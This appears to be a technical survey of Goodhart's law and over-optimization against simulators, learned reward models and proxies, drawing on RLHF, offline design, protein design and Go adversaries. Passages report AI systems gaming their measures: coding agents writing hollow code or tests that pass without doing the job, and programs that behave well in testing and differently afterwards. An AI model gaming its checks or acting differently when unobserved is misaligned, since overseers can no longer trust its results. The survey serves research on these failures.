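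Some recent robots adapt in the way Chen and colleagues' theorem suggests. One humanoid robot walked outdoors without real-world training, using a policy trained on long histories of observations and actions in randomized simulations. To simulate camera images, developers now often rebuild real scenes inside the simulator. In one study, policies trained this way succeeded in 86% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Simulation of touch is less advanced because touch depends on tiny surface details that the usual robot models omit.

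He and Xu also graded the evidence in 185 papers on all kinds of robot transfer, including between tasks and between robots. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications. It is therefore well established that policies can transfer from simulation, but much less certain how reliably they do so.

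### Conditions for safe optimization against a simulator

| Case | Where the model was badly wrong | Could the search get there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | Crossing wires; reflections from the edges of the satellite | Hardly: the design rules limited crossings, and the satellite was fixed | Worked |
| Swimming creatures | Rapid movements | Yes, by twitching | Impossible speeds |
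| Soft robots | Long time steps | Yes, by removing cells | Moved on free energy |
| Airfoils | Lift values between the sampled ones | Yes, with narrow bumps | Worse in practice |
| Robots trained in one simulator | Parameters slightly different from the assumed ones | Yes, by relying on exact values | Mostly failed |
| Robots trained with randomization | Effects that no simulator included | Sometimes | Mostly worked |

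None of these simulators was uniformly accurate over everything an optimizer could have searched. The antenna simulator was reliable only within certain rules, and even there it was off by at least 2 dB in one test. It differs most clearly from the simulators in the failed cases in that its largest known errors depended little on the choices open to the search. In the soft-robot simulator, by contrast, the accuracy of the calculation depended on the design. Before optimizing, engineers can check whether any setting the optimizer controls also affects the time step, the segments or the range of the numbers. If one does, they can fix the numerical settings at values accurate enough for the most demanding design, or reject designs outside the valid range before scoring them.

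Designs with more adjustable parameters also need to be tested under more conditions. Forty shape parameters were too many for a wing tested at one value of lift, and a policy with thousands of parameters can similarly overfit to the exact friction of a single simulator. Testing under more conditions helps, as long as they include the real ones.

The antenna team also checked the winner with a slower simulation and in an anechoic chamber. Only a few finalists needed these checks, so the fast simulator did not have to be right about the thousands of designs that lost. Such checks would have caught the vibrating robots immediately, though they can't reveal a better design that the fast simulator underrated. That hardly mattered for ST5, because the mission only needed an antenna that met its requirements.

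## How much error optimizers extract from learned models

Unlike an antenna simulator, a model learned from data doesn't come with a list of the conditions under which it breaks down. Researchers therefore usually find its worst errors by optimizing against it and then measuring the true value of the options the search selects. Fields differ widely in how soon a search reaches those errors and how much value is lost as a result.

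### The gold reward model

Having people judge every answer would make this experiment very expensive for language models, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each small model and tracked the gold model's score. That score is the true value f here, and the small model's score is the proxy f̂.

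The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. A larger α means more improvement for a given d, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Both curves are flat near the peak, so a small overshoot loses little of the gain. Overshooting the best d by 20% loses 4% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 2% with reinforcement learning. Overshooting by 50% loses 25% and 11%, respectively.

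Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the second cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the first, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The small models were accurate on average over the starting policy's answers, but nobody had a bound on their error that held for every answer. In most runs the KL penalty was zero, so nothing limited the optimizer. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the gold score at a given KL did not improve. The penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

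If the best-of-n curve continued indefinitely, the proxy's overestimates would need a heavier tail than the normal distribution, such as an exponential one. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between proxy and gold contains the term βd², which is β times the KL. With normally distributed error, the gap can grow only in proportion to d.

### Larger reward models, more data and retraining

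Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as parameter count grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, models of every size were barely better than chance.

The size of the optimized model seemed to have little effect on when over-optimization began. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This comparison covers only two sizes, and later results differ. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one when both learned directly from preferences, while in other tests more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

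Developers can also collect new labels during training and refit the reward model. Suppose they split a total distance d into k rounds, and the same α and β apply in each. Every round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would gain 69% more and four rounds 139% more. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as a way to slow over-optimization, with diminishing gains.

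Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever method someone uses to exploit the data, the expected gain is at most

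σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. The K comes from the usual KL bound for a normal distribution. The other term follows because the comparisons carry no information about answers outside the data set. Choosing one of those gains nothing on average, so the best anyone can do is pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws.

Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this limit, which suggests setting K at about that value. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL of about 13.3 nats. Ten times as much data would raise the supported KL to only 15.6 nats and increase the largest possible gain by 8%.

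Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The formula gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The theory also doesn't model how a reward model generalizes from compared answers to new ones, which is most of what a reward model does. The factor p only roughly accounts for this.

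### More accurate judges that train worse writers

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization. If that held generally, developers could judge a reward model's safety by its average accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a clear exception.

The reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge preferred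 the writers trained with answer-only judges.

When the judge and the writer each had 4 billion parameters, training raised the thinking judge's accuracy from 60% to 83.2%. The writer trained against this judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final version would win only about 15% of comparisons with the version at the peak. A writer trained against an untrained thinking judge had 542 points at the same step, and one trained against the trained answer-only judge peaked at 961. Thinking judges taken from the middle of their training sometimes produced better writers than the finished judges, which were more accurate.

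The judges' average accuracy was measured on stories written by people, but the optimizer used stories from a language model that kept changing. The judges' accuracy on those stories was not demonstrated. Each training step drew new pairs of stories, but the same fixed judge labeled them, so its errors were never corrected.

The reasoning itself may not have caused this result, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold judge was also an answer-only model, so the answer-only judges may have shared more of its biases. A smaller follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. Still, the result shows that optimizing against judges can reverse their ranking by test accuracy.

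Developers don't always need to optimize that hard. For WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI reports that picking the best of 64 answers beat its reinforcement learning model. This may be partly because the system could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

### Small decision problems

Language models are too complex for anyone to calculate exactly why the true value falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used problems small enough to solve: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random processes with up to 512 states, and trees. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, used the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength.

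The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on the choice of mixtures, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The result shows that the effect doesn't require neural networks or human preferences.

Geometry explains why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Its value is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. An optimizer that takes the steepest route starts in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the route hits a face, the optimizer must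 slide along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it can be more than 90° from the direction of the true reward, in which case the true reward falls.

This gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between proxy and true reward is known to be at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ away from the true reward, so the true reward cannot fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. This is the same as

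cos φ ≥ sin θ

Here cos φ is the amount a step raises the proxy, divided by the amount a step of the same length straight along the proxy would raise it. With θ = 30°, the optimizer should stop once this ratio falls below one half. The ratio never rises under steepest ascent, so there is no reason to continue in the hope that later steps will be safer.

The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimization as soon as reward could start to fall under any reward function within the angle θ of the proxy. For most of those functions, continuing would have been better. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

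The guarantee here is a form of pessimism, based on a bound that covers the whole reward function, and it holds only if θ is valid. Underestimating θ can lead to as large a drop as having no stopping rule. The damage can also be sudden, in that full optimization takes the policy to a corner of the polytope, and a slight change in the proxy's angle can move it to a completely different corner.

### Designs from a fixed data set

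*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tests optimizers that have to work from past data alone. Its eight tasks include designing the body shapes of two simulated four-legged robots (Ant and D'Kitty), superconducting materials, and DNA sequences that bind to a certain protein. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, scaled so that the worst design in the full data set scores 0 and the best scores 1. A new design can score above 1. The methods see only part of the full data set, without its best designs.

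The simplest method trains a neural network on the data, then changes the 128 best known designs in 200 steps to raise the network's predicted score. If the designs were left unchanged, the method would therefore score as much as the best design in the data. The table compares this method with conservative models, which are trained to avoid overestimates, and with two methods from 2026, one that learns from artificial search paths and one that learns from correctly ordered pairs. The scores in the first four columns come from Qian and colleagues, and those in the last column come from Lyu and colleagues.

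| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative models | Path-based method | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 | 0.506 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.988 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 | 0.686 |

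On the Ant task, the best of the 128 designs produced by gradient ascent had less than half the score of the best starting point. On the eight-letter DNA task, the same method more than doubled the best score. One likely reason for the difference is coverage. The DNA data include about half of all possible eight-letter sequences, while Ant has 60 continuous settings and only about 10,000 known designs. But coverage doesn't explain everything, because gradient ascent lost little on D'Kitty, which has 56 settings and a similar amount of data to Ant.

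The true values can also change abruptly. Trabucco and colleagues varied only the angle of one of the D'Kitty robot's legs, and a small change sharply reduced performance. True performance can therefore drop suddenly during a search even when the model's predictions change smoothly.

Ensembles are another form of pessimism. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes them as a practical remedy for reward models too. The evidence from *Design-Bench* is mixed. In the original tests, optimizing against the lowest prediction of five networks raised the Ant score from 0.293 to 0.479 and the score on a drug-discovery task from 0.307 to 0.653. In the later results that Qian and colleagues report, the same method raised the Ant score only from 0.273 to 0.282. Both improved Ant scores are well below the best known design's score.

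The two methods from 2026 did much better. The path-based method had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods, compared with 12.0 for plain gradient ascent and 10.3 for the conservative models. When Qian and colleagues added their artificial paths to three older methods, the score improved in 13 of 15 cases. The ranking method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, which didn't include the path-based one. In the table, each of the two scores higher than the other on some tasks, mostly by margins no larger than the variation between runs.

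None of these methods has a verified guarantee. The path-based model may be wrong along its search path, and Lyu and colleagues found that the ranking model made more ordering errors farther from the data on a two-input test function. The scoring is also generous because 127 of the 128 designs can fail without affecting the result, so someone who can build only one design should expect a worse result. For superconductors, the designs are scored by another learned model, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with held-out measurements, so a high score may partly reflect that model's errors.

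*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) made the problem harder by giving each method the scores of only the worst 1% of designs. Gradient ascent reached 0.734 on Ant, much more than with all the data. But the searches started from different designs, which the model had picked from the unscored rest of the data set, so the result doesn't mean that less data is better.

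On the eight-letter DNA task, the conservative models scored 0.438, almost exactly the value of the best design in the full data set. Optimizing against them apparently never improved on the starting designs, while plain gradient ascent reached 0.782. Pessimism can therefore prevent much of the possible improvement when the data are poor. Fadhel and colleagues' method scored 0.945 on this task and had the best result on four of six tasks overall. It trains first on many artificial functions that resemble the data, to learn which direction leads uphill, and then on the real scores.

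### Proteins designed by inverting a structure predictor

A structure predictor uses an amino acid sequence to predict the shape the protein will fold into. Designers can use it in reverse by changing a sequence until the predictor confidently predicts a suitable shape. The predictors were trained on natural proteins, which occupy very little of the enormous search space.

In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) started from random sequences and mutated them until a network predicted a well-defined structure. They produced 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, of which 27 were well-behaved and had spectra consistent with the predicted structures. They determined the structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions.

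Later designers optimized sequences against AlphaFold, a much more accurate predictor, but the resulting proteins were mostly insoluble. *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) kept the shapes of these proteins but replaced their sequences using a second model, ProteinMPNN, which had learned from known proteins which sequences go with which shapes. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble and 50 formed the intended single unit or assembly. The median yield of soluble protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per liter of bacterial culture.

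So the search had found shapes that real proteins could adopt, but it had also exploited the predictor's errors about sequences. AlphaFold was accurate on average for natural proteins, but nothing kept the search near them. The second model partly corrected this by pulling the sequences back toward natural ones. This resembles the limit on a quantilizer, although nobody calculated a density ratio or proved a bound. For a designer, the loss was abrupt, because a protein that clumps together is useless however confident the prediction was.

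More recent work combines the two models. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) inverted AlphaFold to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. They kept the part of the sequence that touches the target and used a version of ProteinMPNN to rewrite the rest. Between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which measured correct folding rather than binding.

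### Go programs and trained adversaries

KataGo is a Go program that uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and searches for moves that lead to positions with a high estimate. It plays far better than any human, so its estimates are very accurate on average in positions that arise between strong players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the new program easily. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and a human expert learned to win with it without a computer's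 help.

KataGo loses suddenly here because one misjudged group decides a game it was otherwise winning. The program was accurate on average, but its error had no bound that held across all positions, and its training data included few such rings. The optimizer was also the opponent, so KataGo could not limit how far it departed from normal play, whereas a developer can stop training a language model after 10 nats.

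Retraining helped only against known attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, each against a newly trained adversary. The adversaries still won 91% of games against KataGo after its developers had added hand-made positions with such rings to its training, 81% after repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the defenses only partly repaired even the error the developers knew about.

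## Which Goodhart failures each guarantee prevents

KataGo's estimates were very accurate for games between strong players, but it lost games to a program trained to exploit it. An error bound protects only in the situations it covers, and the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law lead to different situations. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models of regressional and extremal failure, someone sets a threshold and accepts only the options rated above it. In their models of causal failure, someone instead intervenes in the system and changes the measure or one of its causes.

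### Regressional failure

Here the rating is the true value plus normally distributed noise:

f̂(x) = f(x) + noise

The result is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

A uniform bound of ε on the model's error leaves the noise in place but limits the regret it causes to 2ε. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so such a bound can exist only for a finite list of options. If value and noise are both standard normal, the largest error among a million options is about 5, which limits regret to about 10. The average regret is only about 1.4.

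Knowing how the errors arise can help more than reducing them. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values are standard normal and every rating is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The uniform error is 10, so regret is bounded by 20. Yet picking the highest rating among 1,000 options gives a regret of only about 0.2, because it selects the best of the 500 or so overrated options. A Bayesian estimate, which combines the rating with prior knowledge of the values, recovers nearly every true value and reduces the regret to almost zero. For example, a rating of −7 almost certainly belongs to an option worth 3, since a value of −17 is practically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant caution that such estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they are trustworthy only if the prior allows for the true situation.

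### Extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In one, model insufficiency, a formula is nearly right in the range of the data but too simple outside it. Suppose the true value of a setting x is x − x²/10, and the data cover only settings from 0 to 1. Over that range, the line 0.9x has a uniform error (the largest error at any setting) of 0.025. But if the optimizer can choose any setting from 0 to 10, it picks 10, where the line predicts 9 and the true value is 0. The best setting was 5, with a value of 2.5. Over this wider range, the line's uniform error is 9.

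In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different above some rating a:

f(x) = f̂(x) + u if f̂(x) ≤ a

f(x) = f̂(x) + v if f̂(x) > a

The harm occurs when v is much lower than u. The baker's hot-oven loaves fit this description, since ratings up to 81 were within a point of the truth but the ratings of 90 were 40 points too high. Better use of the existing data can sometimes fix model insufficiency. In the example, three exact measurements between 0 and 1 would determine the quadratic. But baking more loaves in ordinary ovens won't show what a very hot oven does to the crust.

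A uniform bound prevents both forms if it covers the extreme region, but a bound on average error permits this kind of failure. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove the second point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* for continuous value functions that range from 0 to 1. For any such function and any positive α and β, however small, some proxy is within α of the true value on all but a share of options smaller than β, yet optimizing it drives the true value to its minimum. The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the worst option. If the α bound held for every option, it would be a uniform bound and the regret could not exceed 2α.

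Cross and colleagues also give an example with four settings of two railroad switches, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a collision. A proxy that is right about the other three but rates the collision at 1 will lead an optimizer to cause it. They stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Causal failure

A model can be right about every option until someone acts on it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a model of wind speeds is used to place windmills. Building many in one area slows the wind there, so even a model that was perfect before construction becomes wrong. In other cases, people change the measurement directly, as when a teacher alters grades. They may also act on a cause that the measurement shares with the goal. For example, training students in general test-taking skills can raise their scores on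 two different tests while making each score a worse guide to the other.

Such a failure can be hard to notice, as a medical example shows. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses past records to predict six-month survival from tumor growth, then treats only the patients with the best predictions, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

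Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumors, and 50% of these patients survive with treatment and 30% without. Of the other patients, 80% survive either way. If the patients with fast-growing tumors go untreated, average survival falls from 65% to 55%. A common measure of a model's discrimination is the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. This rises from 0.66 to 0.75 because the harmed patients already had poor predictions.

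Comparing predicted with actual survival rates would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for these patients and only 30% of them now survive. But a gap can also appear because doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, so those patients do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a setting with two patient groups, that if a model's predicted rates are right both before and after its introduction, the model has not changed outcomes and is therefore useless for the decision.

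This does not contradict the 2ε bound, which requires a forecast for each option the hospital could choose. The options are treatment rules, and the records show survival only under the old rule. A uniform bound prevents causal failure if f̂(x) is within ε of the result of carrying out x, but accuracy on past records does not establish that.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four kinds of Goodhart failure to AI agents that write code. Passing tests normally indicate good code because careful development produces both, but an agent can write passing tests without developing the code carefully. The paper classes this as causal failure. It classes as extremal 2,243 runs whose hollow implementations satisfied the checks without doing the job. Its definitions are looser than Manheim and Garrabrant's, and manipulation of the measurement would describe these runs at least as well.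 Under either label, a test suite gives a useful bound only if its score stays close to correctness on code optimized to pass it.

### Adversarial failure

Manheim and Garrabrant model an adversary who knows how someone else will choose. Suppose a supplier offers the baker recipes, and each rating is the true mark plus an error X. The supplier submits the recipes with the highest value of

profit × X

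If X averages zero and is unrelated to profit, this product has no correlation with profit across all recipes. But the baker keeps only highly rated recipes, for which X is usually positive. Among these, the product is highest when the profit is high, so the baker ends up with recipes that are overrated and profitable for the supplier.

If X were at most ε in size for every recipe the supplier could submit, the baker would lose at most 2ε relative to the best recipe on the list. The theorem gives no protection against a supplier who leaves all the good recipes off the list.

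Incentives can also turn people into adversaries. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Before the reward, more dead cobras meant fewer live ones. A uniform bound would have prevented this failure only if it had held for the number of cobras after people responded to the reward.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The category is broad because an adversary can cause any of the other three kinds of failure. An error bound must therefore hold for everything the other agents might do.

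Demski and Garrabrant point out that the search itself can produce adversaries. A large enough space of programs will contain some that behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Testing then cannot bound the gap between a program's rating, which reflects the tests, and its true value, which depends on later use. They expect this failure to require stronger optimization than the other three, which makes it hard to notice in small trials.

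### Manheim's reply to the 2ε result

David Manheim replied to *Bounding Goodhart's Law* that its result applies only to regressional failure, because it assumes a known, correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure. Whether he is right depends on whether we are asking what follows from the theorem's premise or under what conditions that premise can hold.

The reply is logically too narrow. The general proof uses only the true values and ratings of two options, so it holds however the errors arose. If f(x) is the value of x after everyone has responded to it, and f̂(x) is within ε of f(x) for every available option, the regret is at most 2ε for all four kinds of failure.

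The post's own version covers less than this, but more than regressional failure. It requires the estimated reward to be within ε of the true reward in every state, including states nobody has visited, so it also limits extremal errors in the reward. Manheim is right that it doesn't cover errors about where actions lead. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain may value rain correctly and still fail. The simulation lemma extends the bound to such errors if the transition probabilities are accurate for the actions the agent will take. But it also assumes that these probabilities don't depend on the agent's policy, and an opponent who studies the policy can change them.

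In practice, Manheim's two conditions are close to those needed to establish a small ε. The designers of the ST5 antenna had well-understood physics and no opponent, and even their simulator was accurate only within certain rules. Bounding a model's error after an intervention requires experiments or a correct account of causes, and bounding it against adversaries requires considering every possible response. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that should be avoidable.

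### What the other guarantees cover

Limiting the optimizer protects against an adversary only if the adversary's options are rare in the reference distribution, μ, and the protection weakens as they become more common. If a dishonest supplier provides 0.01% of the recipes and all of them get top ratings, a 1% quantilizer picks one of them 1% of the time. To protect against causal failure, μ must describe actions whose results someone recorded. Records of single windmills would help, but they don't show how a hundred windmills affect one another.

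If the model needs to be accurate only at certain points, carrying out the chosen option and measuring the result will expose an overestimate, whatever its cause. Such a trial is less useful if it can do lasting harm, or if an adversary can behave well until it is over. Pessimism makes a trial unnecessary only if its margin of error covers the effects of intervening and of others' responses.

The theorems about light-tailed error assume that the error is independent of the value and keeps the distribution it had before optimization. A change of regime, an intervention or an adversary can break these assumptions.

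| Kind of failure | Accurate everywhere | Accurate on average, limited optimizer | Accurate at certain points | Extreme errors rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Remains, but costs at most 2ε | Remains, with a limited expected loss | Costs at most the errors at the best and chosen options | Remains, but more search still helps |
| Extremal | Prevented if the bound covers the extreme region | Limited if such options are rare in μ | Prevented if the margin is valid there | Not prevented |
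| Causal | Prevented if the bound holds after the intervention | Limited if μ records the results of actions | Prevented if the margin covers the effects of acting | Not prevented |
| Adversarial | Prevented if the bound holds for every response | Limited by the adversary's share of μ | Prevented if the margin covers every response | Not prevented |

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy often fails because it omits something valuable. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of valuable features that compete for limited resources. The proxy counts only some of them. If the search settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there, because otherwise the optimizer could lower it further and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts.

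Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. If neither feature can fall below 0, the optimizer reaches a happiness of 4.25 and a beauty of 0, for a regret of 2.4. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimizer would give up another 100 units of beauty to raise happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the true value would be about −96.

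The proxy's error therefore grows without limit as the lowest possible level of beauty falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens to every proxy that omits a feature, under a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Compactness requires that, for any given level of value, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. A uniform bound rules out such losses, because a proxy can be within ε everywhere only if changes in the omitted features alone never alter the true value by more than 2ε. Average accuracy doesn't rule them out, because x + 3 would have been an excellent estimate if beauty had always stayed near 3 in the past.

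Neth accepts that proxy optimization can be harmful but argues that Compactness is the wrong explanation. It is too weak, because it implies a large loss only if an omitted feature can fall far enough. An optimizer that starts with 2 of each feature and cannot go below 0 ends at 4.25, which is better than the initial 4. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail then too. Neth proposes two other conditions:

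- Minimal Balance: every best state has some omitted feature above its minimum. The proxy's final state is then never the best one.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

With 3 of each feature at the start, Actual Balance holds and the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. These conditions are easier to accept than Compactness, but they depend only on the order of the states, so they don't determine how large the loss is. In Neth's example of a bounded true value, an S-shaped function converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1. Minimal Balance holds, but optimizing for happiness alone lowers the value only from 0.999 to 0.986. An error bound of ε = 0.01 would allow this loss and guarantee that it could not exceed 0.02.

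One remedy is to forbid the optimizer from changing the features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy is then exactly right about every state the optimizer can reach. If the optimizer starts with 3 of each feature and must hold beauty at 3, it can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. But Neth points out that a feature is hard to hold constant if nobody can measure it. Neth also considers stopping the optimizer as soon as the true value starts to fall, which requires someone to notice the fall in time.

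*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will do worse than one that follows an uninformed policy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

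A proxy that includes every feature can still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible levels of the features are bounded, optimizing such a proxy can lead to any state in which no feature can rise without another falling, including the worst of these. In Neth's example with a minimum of 0, the worst such state is worth 4.25. Optimizing a proxy that counts happiness twice as much as beauty leads to a state worth only 0.17 less than the best one, but if the proxy counts happiness 19 times as much, the result has no beauty, just as if the proxy had left beauty out.
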